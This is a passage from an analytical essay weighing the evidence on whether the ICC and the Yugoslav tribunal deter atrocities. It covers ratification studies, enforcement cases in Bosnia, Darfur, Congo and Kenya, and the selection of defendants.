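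Cacciatori and Kivimäki also found that violence fell less when an ICC operation had more deterrent force behind it, meaning military resources of great powers that could in principle help the court catch people. Becker's formula implies the opposite. They conclude that the ICC reduces violence through cooperation and dialogue rather than by imposing itself. That may be right, but great powers are also more likely to intervene in the wars that are hardest to stop, where deaths would fall more slowly even if the soldiers helped. The study's main measure of deaths also includes combatants, whose deaths in battle are usually not crimes. A fall in that total may mean that a war was ending, which would be compellence rather than deterrence.

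### Do states join because killing is already falling?

The most serious objection to all the results on ratification is that governments choose whether to ratify. Peaceful democracies can easily join the ICC because they never expect to face it. By Dancy's count, new civil conflicts broke out in 3.3% of country-years for ICC members and 6.1% for non-members between 1998 and 2020, but this gap alone doesn't show that membership prevents conflict.

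Comparing a country only with itself removes that problem, and Jo and Simmons report that this method gave results consistent with their main ones. But it cannot separate the ICC's effect from changes already under way in a country. For example, a government might kill 400 civilians in one year, 200 in the next and 100 in the third because a reforming president is bringing the army under control. The president then ratifies the Rome Statute, and deaths keep halving, to 50, 25 and 12. Average deaths fall from 233 a year before ratification to 29 after, a drop of 88% that the ICC did not cause. Jo and Simmons see such liberal reform as the main threat to their conclusions.

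They answer it partly by adding measures of what governments seemed to want. One records whether a state had accepted peacekeepers or granted amnesties, and another whether it had held human rights trials or truth commissions. With these included, the ratio for ratification was about 0.60, not far from the original 0.531, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Another reply uses *matching*. A researcher sorts country-years into groups with similar characteristics, such as democracy, the rule of law and civil war, and drops any group that has only members or only non-members of the ICC. The researcher can then compare, for example, unstable democracies at war that had ratified with unstable democracies at war that had not. Jo and Simmons got similar results this way. They acknowledge that matching can only account for characteristics that have been measured, which leaves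 out things like a new defence minister's private intentions.

In principle, *instrumental variables* can deal with unmeasured causes. The method needs a factor that makes a state more likely to ratify but has no other influence on killing. If states with that factor later killed less, the difference would have to come from ratification. Jo and Simmons include an estimate of this kind in an appendix, which depends on the assumption that their factor affects killing only through ratification. Such factors are hard to find. Several researchers have found that states dependent on foreign economies are more likely to ratify, but dependence would be a poor instrument because Jo and Simmons argue that dependent governments restrain themselves for fear of losing aid.

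*In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel, 2018) examines whether the ICC deters human rights abuses by governments. Appel argues that the court's investigations harm leaders at every stage, which makes abuse less worthwhile even if no trial follows. Leaders of states that had ratified the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, committed fewer abuses than other leaders, and the result held across several methods designed to address the usual objections.

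Dancy found no clear effect of ratification, but his estimate is similar in size to Jo and Simmons's. He estimates about 30 fewer deaths per country-year after a state joins. Against an average of 53 deaths, that is a fall of more than half, compared with Jo and Simmons's 47%. His estimate is so uncertain, though, that the true figure could be a fall of 74 or a rise of 14. Including every peaceful country adds thousands of observations but little information about governments that might kill.

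### What the death counts leave out

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the Uppsala figures, which include a government or armed group in a given year only if it killed at least 25 civilians. If an army kills 40 civilians one year and 24 the next, the data show a drop to zero, which can look like complete success. A rise from zero to 24 does not appear at all.

Jo and Simmons treated every country-year without a recorded figure as zero. Some of those years were peaceful, but in others the database's compilers could not establish who had done the killing or how many had died. Jo and Simmons call this choice conservative, but it is only conservative if unexplained killings are as common after a state joins the ICC as before. If fear of prosecution leads a commander to use an unofficial militia, the compilers may no longer be able to attribute the deaths to the government, and the drop in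 recorded government killings will look like deterrence.

Errors in media reports could make the court's effect look smaller or larger than it is. An ICC investigation attracts journalists and human rights workers, who find killings that would otherwise have gone uncounted, and this would make the effect look smaller. If a government expelled reporters as soon as the prosecutor showed an interest, fewer killings would be reported and the effect would look larger. Jo and Simmons checked the figures against a separate dataset of mass killing by states and found more than 90% overlap. This is reassuring about large massacres but less so about small ones, where the threshold matters most.

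The figures also cover only killing. Jo and Simmons chose it because it is easier to observe and compare than rape or the recruitment of children, where outsiders often cannot tell a soldier's age. Leaders who fear a court might give up the crimes that are easiest to count and carry on with the others. Dancy reports that Broache, who had found the error in the rebel data, and Kore studied sexual violence by government forces in 2023 and found that ICC interventions may make it worse. Dancy notes that they offer no general theory of why. The ICC may intervene where soldiers are already committing more rape, or its presence may lead more victims to come forward. But if the finding is real, a fall in killings is a poor guide to how civilians are being treated.

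### What holds up

The evidence on governments is stronger than the rest. It is reasonable to believe that joining the ICC made some governments kill fewer civilians, though nobody can say confidently how many fewer. A sceptic can argue that the governments that joined were already reforming and would have improved anyway. But that doesn't obviously explain why the improvement was concentrated in countries with foreign aid and press scrutiny. Favouritism by donors might explain this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that governments that joined the court worried about losing their funding.

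ICC investigations probably reduce killing in the country concerned. Dancy, and Cacciatori and Kivimäki, reached that conclusion with different methods, and an increase in national prosecutions plausibly explains the effect. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the court tends to get involved after the worst of the killing is over, which inflates every estimate. The figure of 370 lives saved a year is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect of the next investigation.

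After the correction, the case that the court deters rebels is weak, and the case that sentences in The Hague restrain killers on other continents is weaker still. Governments have more to lose than most rebels do, and the court's influence seems to have depended heavily on whether others were prepared to impose those losses.

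## Enforcement: what happens when a court cannot make arrests

Foreign donors help decide whether a government faces social penalties for massacres, and foreign governments also decide whether the ICC's legal penalty is ever imposed. Enforcement is the power to carry out a decision, which for a criminal court mostly means getting the suspect into the courtroom. It is separate from jurisdiction, the legal right to try a case, and from severity, the harshness of the punishment after conviction. A regulator might have a clear right to impose an enormous fine on Arden, the chatbot developer, but Arden would never have to pay if it kept its staff and money in a country that ignored the regulator.

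In Becker's formula, if nobody will make the arrest, the expected legal sanction is zero regardless of the evidence or the length of the sentence, and only social consequences can deter the offender. Most cross-country studies count a warrant the same way whether or not anyone was prepared to execute it, so the effect of enforcement is easier to see in individual wars.

### The Yugoslav tribunal before and after July 1997

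The Security Council founded the ICTY in May 1993, during the Bosnian war. According to the ICTY's own history, the authorities in Serbia and Montenegro, in Croatia, and in Republika Srpska (the Bosnian Serb territory) refused to arrest or hand over the people it had indicted, and often protected them.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and murdered more than 8,000 men and boys. The tribunal had existed for two years by then. It indicted Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, and his general, Ratko Mladić, later that month, but both stayed free. The indictment kept Karadžić out of the peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, because he risked arrest if he entered the United States.

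Bosnian Serb leaders knew the tribunal existed. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe during the Kosovo war, recalled in the International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020) that Karadžić would tell Mladić to clear out a village without violating international law. Clark thought that Karadžić was covering himself, and that Serb leaders understood the law very well but did not expect it to be enforced against them until NATO started arresting people.

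NATO sent troops to Bosnia after the peace agreement of December 1995. They were allowed to detain indicted people they encountered on duty, but Clark says the Americans had decided not to search for them, for fear of provoking more fighting. By the ICTY's count, more than 50 suspects were still at large in mid-1997 and only eight were in custody.

On 10 July 1997, British special forces tried to arrest two Bosnian Serbs, Simo Drljača and Milan Kovačević, in the town of Prijedor. Prosecutors had kept the indictments secret so that the men would not hide. NATO (1997) announced the same day that Drljača had fired at the troops, who shot back. Drljača died, and the troops sent Kovačević to The Hague. In December, NATO troops detained two Bosnian Croats near Vitez (NATO 1998).

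The Prijedor raid required no new legal powers. IWPR's *Kovacevic's Arrest And Indictment* (1997), a news report from that week, points out that NATO only had to interpret its existing mandate a little more broadly. The episode is unusually informative because the tribunal had the same jurisdiction and sentences in August 1997 as in June, and the main change was the chance of arrest.

Suspects began surrendering within months. In February 1998, three Bosnian Serbs accused of crimes in Bosanski Šamac gave themselves up. *Justice in The Hague, Peace in the Former Yugoslavia?* (1998) attributes the surrenders that began that month to fear of further arrests. In April, two more suspects from the Prijedor area did not resist when soldiers came to their homes, which brought the number in custody to 25, according to IWPR's *SFOR Strikes Again* (1998).

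These men surrendered because they risked capture for old crimes, more than two years after the war in Bosnia had ended, so their surrenders don't show that arrests prevented new crimes. The evidence for that has to come from the next war, in Kosovo, a Serbian province where most people were ethnic Albanians. Serbian forces fought Albanian rebels there in 1998 and 1999 and killed and expelled civilians on a large scale, while NATO was arresting suspects in nearby Bosnia.

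The political scientist Jacqueline McAllister interviewed Serb veterans of the Kosovo war. They told her that they knew about the tribunal but thought NATO would not arrest them as long as they stayed inside what was left of Yugoslavia, which included Kosovo. If Clark is right, their leaders were more worried, but they responded by hiding evidence. Serbian forces trucked the bodies of murdered Kosovars into Serbia, where a local police chief found bodies inside a truck that had ended up in a river. It is hard to count this as a success for the law, since the victims were already dead.

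The tribunal announced its indictment of Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, in late May 1999, and about a week later he agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. Clark, who had urged the prosecutor to go ahead, credits the indictment with ending Milošević's habit of stalling European diplomats. McAllister suspects that the loss of Russian support mattered more, and she thinks the indictment mainly affected NATO's own members, who were losing enthusiasm for the bombing campaign. The bombing, which lasted 78 days, is another obvious reason he gave in. Even if the indictment helped, forcing a leader to end a war is compellence rather than deterrence.

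Political change in Serbia and Croatia around 2000 made their governments more cooperative, and by July 2011 the ICTY had accounted for all 161 people it had indicted. But a commander deciding whether to kill civilians in 1993 could not have known this would happen.

### McAllister's three conditions

McAllister (2020), in *Deterring Wartime Atrocities*, argues that a tribunal operating during a war is most likely to deter when three conditions hold at the same time. She tested this on fourteen armed groups from the Yugoslav wars, using hundreds of interviews with veterans and witnesses, according to *When Tribunals Deter Atrocities*, a summary of the research.

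The first condition is that prosecutors get help reaching crime scenes, evidence and suspects, as they eventually did from NATO in Bosnia. The second is that the armed group relies on *liberal constituencies*, meaning foreign governments or other backers who would withdraw their help if the group committed atrocities. The third is centralised command, because a leader's fear of prosecution in The Hague protects nobody if his men ignore his orders.

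The second condition involves what Jo and Simmons call social deterrence, and it is why she does not expect arrests to be enough. A rebel commander who needs American or European support can lose the war because of a massacre, even if nobody arrests him. Milošević had less to lose in this way because his most important foreign contacts included Russia.

McAllister found no deterrence in the wars in Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo, but she found some in Macedonia in 2001, when ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government. The tribunal's staff were there early, and NATO and others were ready to help them when the fighting got worse. She told the International Security Podcast that some fighters held back from things they would have liked to do because they were so worried about war crimes charges.

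McAllister's interviews are better evidence of motive than a death count, but veterans have good reasons to say that they respected the law, and memories of a war change over the years. The Macedonian conflict was also short and, from the start, the least brutal of the wars, which McAllister thinks helped the tribunal. Both sides had reason to fear a military response, because NATO had bombed Serbia only two years earlier, and both hoped for good relations with the West. They might have restrained themselves for these reasons even without the tribunal. With fourteen groups and so few successes, nobody can work out how much each condition contributes.

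Snyder and Vinjamuri argue in *Trials and Errors* that the tribunals for Yugoslavia and central Africa "utterly failed to deter" later abuses, and that amnesties and truth commissions have done better because powerful people cooperate with them. McAllister's findings for Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo support the first claim. The disagreement is about whether a tribunal with better support could have deterred more abuses, and Macedonia gives a modest reason to think so.

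### Darfur

The ICC's experience in Sudan is a harder test because the government was responsible for much of the killing. After rebels in the western region of Darfur attacked government targets in 2003, the army bombed villages and gave weapons to local militias known as the Janjaweed. Sudan had not joined the ICC, but the Security Council referred the situation to the court on 31 March 2005. China, which bought Sudan's oil, and the United States, which opposed the court, abstained rather than veto the referral.

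The first warrants came two years later, for Ahmed Harun, a government minister, and Ali Kushayb, a militia commander. Sudan refused to hand them over. President Omar al-Bashir even put Harun in charge of an inquiry into human rights abuses in Darfur.

*Evaluating the International Criminal Court's performance* (Hörtnagl, 2020), a prize-winning master's dissertation, examined how many civilians died in the 90 days after each of six steps by the court or the Security Council, adjusting for the intensity of the fighting and for news coverage. The table applies its ratios to a day on which 10 civilians would otherwise have died, and the ranges are based on its standard errors.

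| Step | Deaths instead of 10 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council referral, March 2005 | 3.5 | 1.4 to 8.7 |
| Investigation opened, June 2005 | 4.3 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Warrants for Harun and Kushayb, April 2007 | 55 | 12 to 260 |
| First warrant for al-Bashir, March 2009 | 19 | 9 to 39 |
| Second warrant for al-Bashir, July 2010 | 7.6 | 1.9 to 30 |
| Warrant for Hussein, defence minister, March 2012 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 |

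Hörtnagl attributes the pattern to the strength of foreign support. In 2005 the Security Council appeared to support the court, so Sudanese leaders had some reason to fear it. By 2007 the court needed governments to arrest particular men, and none tried. A shorter version, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocities?* (Hörtnagl 2021), concludes that prosecutors should issue warrants carefully, with political plans for executing them, because warrants can lead to more violence.

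The "more than five-fold" rise that he reports after the first warrants is hard to reconcile with his own yearly totals of 916 civilian deaths in 2006, 1,148 in 2007 and 839 in 2008. Deaths in 2006 averaged 229 per quarter. At 5.5 times that rate, about 1,260 people would have died in three months, more than in all of 2007. The likely explanation is that the model covers only the 919 days on which the conflict database recorded violence, out of more than 3,200 in the period. It therefore measures how deadly those days were, and a few very bad ones could produce the result. The figures also cover all of Sudan except what is now South Sudan, rather than just Darfur.

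The timing has other explanations too. A 2006 peace agreement had failed, and the rebel movements were splitting into rival factions. The cause of the fall in deaths after the referral is just as uncertain. The database records 3,253 deaths in the last nine months of 2004 and 779 in all of 2005. By 2005 the government's campaign had emptied many villages, so fewer people were left there to kill. Hörtnagl warns against drawing conclusions from the last row, because the conflict had mostly subsided by 2012.

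Al-Bashir responded to his first warrant by expelling more than a dozen aid organisations, which left over a million people without food, water or medical help. The table draws on a database of violent deaths, so it leaves out anyone who died of hunger or disease as a result. This retaliation is clearer evidence than the statistics that an unenforced warrant can make things worse, because al-Bashir acted immediately and the warrant clearly provoked him.

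In the two months after his second warrant, al-Bashir visited Chad and Kenya, ICC members with a duty to arrest him, and the Security Council did nothing about it. Kushayb surrendered in 2020, thirteen years after his warrant and a year after the army overthrew al-Bashir.

The Security Council also referred the situation in Libya to the court in 2011. Hörtnagl cites a study by Hillebrecht that found moderately fewer civilian casualties after the court's actions, especially early in the conflict. The court had much stronger international backing in Libya, but NATO was also bombing the Libyan army, so the court's effect is very difficult to isolate.

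### Congo

Bosco Ntaganda, a suspect in the Democratic Republic of Congo, was at first out of the ICC's reach but later came into its custody. He had been a senior commander under Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader. The court issued a secret warrant for Ntaganda in 2006, mainly over the use of child soldiers, and made it public in April 2008. A year later the government signed a peace deal with his new group, the CNDP, and took its fighters into the national army, where Ntaganda became a general.

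In March 2012 Lubanga became the first person convicted by the ICC. Ntaganda mutinied that spring and helped form a new rebel group, M23. He surrendered at the American embassy in Rwanda a year later. *Irrelevance, Instigation, and Prevention*, an article by the political scientist Michael Broache, links Lubanga's conviction with more violence and Ntaganda's surrender with less.

The conviction plausibly helped prompt the mutiny. Ntaganda had lived safely under a warrant for years, and then the court convicted his former chief of crimes he was also wanted for. He still had troops, so he could respond by fighting. But there were other reasons to rebel. He accused the government of breaking the 2009 deal, and Rwanda was willing to back a new rebellion. The conviction may have affected when he rebelled more than whether he did.

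*Justice v. The Terminator*, by Jo, Simmons and Park, compares M23's killings of civilians after each of the later events with a projection from the trend before it. M23 killed about 20 more civilians a month than projected after the court issued a second warrant for Ntaganda in July 2012, and about 2 fewer a month than projected after his surrender.

The first estimate is weak because the trend begins twelve months before the warrant, and M23 had existed for only about four of those months. Killings by a new rebel group would normally rise as it grew. The second estimate is small, and killings exceeded the projection for two months before subsiding.

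The surrender also had several possible causes. Western governments had cut aid to Rwanda over its support for M23, and President Obama called the Rwandan president in December 2012. Ntaganda had lost a power struggle inside the group and fled to Rwanda. In the month he surrendered, the UN authorised a special brigade to attack the rebels, and M23 was defeated by the end of that year. Any of these could have reduced the killing, although Jo and colleagues tried to adjust for peacekeepers, sanctions and military operations.

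### Armed groups and their backers

Jo and colleagues conclude from Congo that a warrant restrains an armed group only if the group's support is fragile. They call a group's mix of foreign sponsors, smuggling income and local help its *support portfolio*. A warrant may persuade a foreign sponsor to drop a group. If the group has little other support, it must make peace or win over local civilians, and either way it has less reason to kill them, but a group with rich backers can carry on.

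One study of 385 armed groups active between 1989 and 2019 compared those whose leaders faced warrants with similar groups whose leaders did not. Groups with weak support killed about 5 fewer civilians a month over the thirteen months from the warrant, or 65 in total. Groups with strong support killed about 4 more a month for the first five months, after which the difference faded.

Only six groups in the study's sample of 385 had a leader under warrant, and the comparison of killings uses five of them, divided between weak and strong support. The evidence that warrants reduce foreign support comes from two groups, the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu group in Congo. Their support fell for about three years and then started to recover.

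The FDLR also illustrates how hard it is to tell a warrant from an arrest. In October 2010 French police arrested Callixte Mbarushimana, the group's secretary, who was living in France. The FDLR's killings then fell far below the projected level, and Jo and colleagues put this down to its weak support. But he was in a cell, so the warrant was also unusually well enforced. The projection depends on very high killing in 2009 after a joint offensive by the Congolese and Rwandan armies, which would probably have subsided anyway. (The judges refused to confirm the charges in December 2011, so even a failed case may have had some effect.)

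This theory would need to explain other ways rebels have reacted to prosecution. Kim (2026), in *Double Bound*, notes that the Séléka in the Central African Republic sought a settlement, the Justice and Equality Movement in Sudan escalated, and the Lord's Resistance Army gradually faded. The idea that backers matter fits both McAllister's second condition and the earlier finding about governments and foreign aid, which is stronger support for it than the evidence from five matched rebel groups.

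### Kenya

The Kenyan cases failed even though nobody had to arrest the accused. More than 1,100 people died in fighting between political and ethnic groups after the disputed election of December 2007. The ICC opened its investigation in 2010 and in 2011 summoned six prominent Kenyans, who came to The Hague voluntarily. Judges sent four of them to trial, including Uhuru Kenyatta, who had backed the president in 2007, and William Ruto, who had backed the opposition.

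The next election, in March 2013, was far more peaceful. Kenyatta and Ruto ran together and won, becoming president and deputy president while still under charges. They now controlled the state whose help the prosecutor needed. Witnesses withdrew or changed their accounts. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, complaining that the government had withheld evidence, and the judges ended Ruto's case in April 2016.

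Kenya's peaceful 2013 election had several possible causes, and the court was only one of them. Politicians had just seen that inciting violence could lead to The Hague, which gave the candidates a strong reason to be careful. But Kenya also had a new constitution and a newly created Supreme Court, which settled the dispute over the result. Many Kenyans feared a repeat of 2007, and churches, journalists and the police had all prepared for one.

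The alliance between the two accused is probably the most important alternative explanation. Kenyatta's Kikuyu and Ruto's Kalenjin supporters fought each other in the Rift Valley in 2008 but voted for the same ticket in 2013. The charges may have helped bring the two men together, since both wanted the cases to end. If so, the ICC contributed to peace by giving them a shared interest in defeating the court, rather than by making them afraid to commit new crimes. Police killed dozens of people around the 2017 election, after the cases had collapsed, but the killings did not reach the scale of the violence after the 2007 election.

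Kenyatta attended hearings in The Hague, but the prosecutor still could not put him on trial. Enforcement therefore includes control over evidence and witnesses as well as arrests.

### The ICC's position now

The ICC has less help from the United States than the ICTY had in 1997. Just Security's *The Int'l Criminal Court as a "Strategic Weapon"* (2026) describes how President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 over the court's investigations into the United States and Israel. In August 2026 his administration also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. Such sanctions freeze any U.S. assets of the people named and bar Americans from doing business with them, which can cut court staff off from banks and other services they need for ordinary work. The day after the first sanctions, 79 member states declared their support for the court.

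Hungary gave notice in 2025 that it was leaving the court, and the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September of that year that they were leaving too. A withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice. The court keeps its jurisdiction over earlier crimes, as in Duterte's case, but withdrawals give suspects more places to go.

Countries have also failed to hand over suspects while still members of the court. Mongolia welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024, eighteen months after the court issued a warrant for him over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In January 2025 Italy arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan prison official, and then flew him home on a government plane. Hungary received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that April. The ICC's judges found that all three countries had broken their obligations. The judges cannot fine a state.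 They can only report it to the other members or, in some cases, to the Security Council.

According to Hörtnagl, the International Criminal Court had convicted four people by March 2020, and thirteen defendants were still at large. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, had been wanted for twenty years when judges confirmed the charges against him in his absence in November 2025.

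Just Security argues that a warrant harms a leader even without an arrest, because it limits travel and damages the leader's standing at home and abroad. Putin's absence from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have had a duty to arrest him, gives this some support. But he has continued the war, from which he hopes to gain far more than he lost by missing a summit.

Duterte's arrest shows that enforcement can still come unexpectedly. The Philippines had left the ICC six years earlier, and his successor's government was not generally enthusiastic about the court, but it had fallen out badly with Duterte and his family. He no longer controlled the police by then, so his arrest gives other leaders at risk of arrest a reason to stay in office.

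## Selectivity: who is prosecuted and who learns they are safe

A prosecutor has to choose a suspect like Duterte before any government can arrest him. Selectivity is the choice of which wrongdoers to pursue when only a few can be pursued. In its first 22 years, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued 49 arrest warrants and 9 summonses, according to its fact sheet *The Court Today* (2024). Its 2024 budget was about €187 million, for investigations and trials spread over several continents.

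Human Rights Watch (2016) called the selection of cases the earliest and most visible measure of whether the court will bring justice to victims. Perpetrators can also see which cases are selected, and a commander who notices that the prosecutor never prosecutes men like him learns that he is safe.

### Budget, gravity and power

A prosecutor may decline to prosecute a suspect because money is short, because other people's crimes are worse, or because the suspect is too powerful. These reasons affect deterrence differently.

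A small budget lowers everyone's risk of punishment, and does so equally if the prosecutor chooses defendants by lottery. Suppose a war involves 50 army commanders and 50 rebel commanders. Each would gain 10 from a massacre and lose 100 if punished, and the court can punish eight people. In a lottery among all 100, each faces an 8% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 8, which is less than the gain of 10, so all of them go ahead. If the prosecutor instead announces that only rebels will face trial, each rebel's chance of punishment rises to 16% and the expected loss to 16. The rebels then hold back, but the army commanders go ahead because they face no risk of punishment.

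The one-sided policy is unfair, but it prevents 50 massacres, while the lottery prevents none. It could also prevent the other 50. Once the rebels hold back, the prosecutor has eight trials to spare and can use them to threaten the army commanders, as long as any rebel who starts killing again is prosecuted first. Real courts are much less effective than this, but the example shows why a small budget need not ruin deterrence if the prosecutor can move on to the next group, which a prosecutor who is afraid to charge the army cannot do.

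A prosecutor who selects cases by gravity takes the worst crimes first. This gives a commander a reason to keep his crimes smaller than those of other commanders, which may save lives, but it does little to protect villages where he would kill ten people rather than a thousand. He also has to guess how grave a crime must be to be prosecuted. Bådagård and Klamberg (2018), in *The Gatekeeper of the ICC*, describe the legal criteria as relatively open, which gives the prosecutor considerable discretion. A contributor to ICC Forum's *The Gravity Question* argues that the prosecutor's definition of gravity is too uncertain and too narrow to serve deterrence. Uncertainty could lead a cautious commander to stay well below the likely threshold, though probably only if he already believes the court might notice him.

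Political power can affect who is prosecuted even if the prosecutor is neutral. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a referral, as Russia and China did for Syria in 2014. Governments also control much of the evidence and know who the witnesses are. This kind of protection weakens deterrence the most because the people who have it usually know they do.

### Whom the court has charged

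In January 2004 the ICC's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, announced his interest in Uganda at a London press conference beside President Yoweri Museveni, who had asked the court to investigate. Museveni's army had committed international crimes in the region, but the court has never charged anyone on his side.

Johns and Parente (2022), in *The Politics of Punishment*, counted everyone who had received an ICC warrant or summons by the end of 2021, except people accused only of offences such as witness tampering. They recorded which side each suspect was on at the time of the alleged crime. The table combines their count with the percentages in a later summary.

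| How the case reached the court | Government side | Government's opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own government referred it | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| The Security Council referred it, or the prosecutor acted alone | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All cases | 16 | 21 | 37 |

The totals look fairly balanced, but the rows do not. When a government invited the court in, the prosecutor almost always charged that government's enemies. The one exception is hardly an exception. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, had sent troops to help the president of the Central African Republic, who then lost power in a coup. The new president asked the ICC to investigate. By the time of Bemba's arrest he was also the main rival of Congo's president, having forced him into a run-off election. (The court convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018.)

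Johns and Parente describe several ways a government can steer a case. It can limit which crimes it refers to the court. The Central African Republic referred its own situation in 2004 and again later, but both referrals left out the atrocities its forces committed between 2005 and 2008, and its parliament passed an amnesty for them. A government can also supply evidence against its enemies. Ugandan security forces had intercepted the Lord's Resistance Army's radio messages, and the prosecution relied heavily on the recordings against Dominic Ongwen, one of the group's commanders. In the trial of Thomas Lubanga, the Congolese militia leader, the prosecution used seven local go-betweens to find witnesses. The judges found that at least three had produced unreliable evidence, and one go-between worked for Congolese intelligence.

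Even if the defendants were guilty, a dictator can regard the court as a weapon against his rivals. Johns and Parente report in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dictators and the ICC* that, in dictatorships that joined, the share of years without any recorded political violence rose from 71% before joining to 83% after, and dictators were half as likely to lose office. They argue that membership makes violence somewhat riskier for the dictator and much riskier for his opponents, so both use less of it.

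If they are right, one-sided prosecution can reduce killing overall, as it did among the imaginary commanders. But the figures compare the same countries before and after joining, so they share the weakness of the other results on ratification. A dictator may join once he feels secure, and secure dictators face fewer revolts whether or not they belong to a court. *Dictators and the ICC* is more concerned with the political effects than with the death toll, because a court that helps rulers survive may protect civilians in the short term while keeping their oppressors in power for decades.

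Indictment does seem to hurt leaders. *The Power and Politicized Expansion of the International Criminal Court*, a dissertation from Emory University, links the court's jurisdiction with longer and more peaceful terms in office, but finds that an indicted leader becomes much more likely to lose power. A ruler under the court's jurisdiction therefore seems to benefit from avoiding indictment.

### Governments and rebels in African wars

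In a 2023 study of African civil wars, McAllister examined killings of civilians by government forces and rebel groups, and how many steps the ICC took to pursue suspects during each war. She counted fighters as deterred if they gave up a crime entirely or committed less of it. She expected only rebels to respond, because the court would find it easier to pursue rebel leaders than officials protected by a state.

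The results matched her expectation. Government forces showed no sign of restraint. Rebels, the target of most of the court's actions, appeared to kill fewer civilians as the court became more active. She considers the evidence on rebels highly suggestive but not conclusive. She found no evidence that the court made either side more violent.

Governments probably ignored the court partly because it did not prosecute their members, especially in countries like Uganda that had invited it. But the prosecutor did charge members of the government in Sudan, including President al-Bashir, who retaliated. If selection were the whole explanation, the Sudanese government should have shown more restraint than the Ugandan one. More plausibly, the threat of prosecution deters only when it is directed at the right people and they face some prospect of arrest. Rebels are more likely to face both the threat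 and the prospect of arrest, since their own government usually wants them caught.

That same government is usually also attacking the rebels, which makes the finding on them harder to interpret. A rebel group that is losing ground may kill fewer people because it reaches fewer villages. The court is also busiest in wars that have attracted peacekeepers, sanctions and foreign military aid. Jo and colleagues found that well-supported groups seemed to kill more for a few months after a warrant. That estimate comes from very few groups, but it does not fit easily with McAllister's finding that the court did not increase killing.

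McAllister's conclusion on governments seems to contradict Jo and Simmons, who found that governments responded to the ICC more clearly than rebels did. Just Security treats her newer study as tempering theirs, but the two studies mostly examined different situations. Many of Jo and Simmons's observations are years of peace, so their ratification results describe how joining the court affects governments in general, many of which had donors to please. McAllister's governments were fighting wars, some of them for survival. A government could easily behave better after joining the court in peacetime and then stop caring about it when rebels approached the capital.

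The two studies also measured the court's activity differently. Jo and Simmons's worldwide count cannot show whether a government was responding to cases against its own side. The results for rebels differ only slightly, since Jo and Simmons's corrected estimate is weaker than McAllister's but points in the same direction.

### The charge of bias against Africa

All 37 people in Johns and Parente's table faced charges over events in Africa. The court issued its first warrants over events elsewhere in June 2022, for three men wanted over the 2008 war in Georgia. Long before then, African Union countries had threatened to leave the court, saying the prosecutor was singling out African leaders.

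Smeulers, Weerdesteijn and Hola tested the charge of bias against Africa in *The Selection of Situations by the ICC* (2015). They used the Uppsala conflict data, an index of political terror and an index of failing states to list the ten worst-affected countries in each year from 2002 to 2011, then compared the lists with the prosecutor's choices. Tilburg University's summary, *International Criminal Court not biased against Africa* (2015), gives the main results.

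Eight countries were the worst overall, and only three of them had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The prosecutor was investigating two, Congo and Côte d'Ivoire, and had opened a preliminary examination of the third, Afghanistan. He could act in the other five only if their governments or the Security Council let him. The Council referred Sudan but not the remaining four, including Iraq. Among the ten member states with the most serious violations, the prosecutor was investigating four, all African, and examining three more: Afghanistan, Colombia and Guinea. The researchers concluded that he had generally pursued the gravest situations within his jurisdiction. Many of these were in Africa because it had many serious conflicts and many member states.

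This is a good defence of the prosecutor, at least for that decade, but a weaker defence of the system. If Iraq's rulers were out of reach because the Council did not act, they were as safe from prosecution, and as little deterred by it, as if the prosecutor had been biased in their favour.

The study tested the choice of countries, not the choice of defendants within them. The gravity of the crimes might explain why the prosecutor went to Uganda, but it does not easily explain why he charged only rebels there. Suppose rebels had committed seven in ten of the relevant crimes in the countries that referred themselves. If the prosecutor had picked 17 suspects without regard to side, the chance of getting no more than one from the government side would have been about 2%. That figure is too low, because the suspects were not chosen independently (the five warrants in Uganda were all for leaders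 of the same rebel group). Even so, governments' control over evidence and arrests explains the pattern better than gravity alone.

African governments had also requested several of the investigations, which counts against the idea that the court imposed itself on the continent. But those requests also support the other complaint, because the row in the table with 16 opponents and one government ally comes from them.

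### Putin, Netanyahu and the change since 2022

The court now also pursues suspects from outside Africa. In March 2023 it issued warrants for Putin and for Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights. In November 2024 it issued them for Netanyahu, his former defence minister Yoav Gallant and a Hamas commander. Warrants for two Taliban leaders followed in July 2025, a few months after Duterte's arrest. By then the court had 16 situations, nine in Africa and seven elsewhere, according to the International Criminal Court (2025). Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, reports that in March 2026 the prosecutor's office opened an investigation into deportations and persecution by Belarus that took place partly on Lithuanian soil.

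Most of these suspects were on the government side, and several lead countries that never joined the court. The prosecutor could reach them because their alleged crimes took place in a state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Staying out of the Rome Statute therefore no longer protects a leader who sends troops abroad, though it still protects one who kills only his own citizens, unless the Security Council intervenes.

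The change extends to convictions. Johns and Parente wrote that everyone then in prison after an ICC conviction had challenged a government. But in October 2025 the court convicted Ali Kushayb, whose Janjaweed militia had fought for Sudan's government.

Power now protects leaders less from being charged and more from being arrested. The chance that the court will charge a Russian or Israeli leader has risen from almost nothing, but the chance of arrest remains close to zero as long as he stays in office and chooses his destinations carefully. In Becker's terms, the expected legal penalty has therefore barely changed, even if the social consequences have grown.

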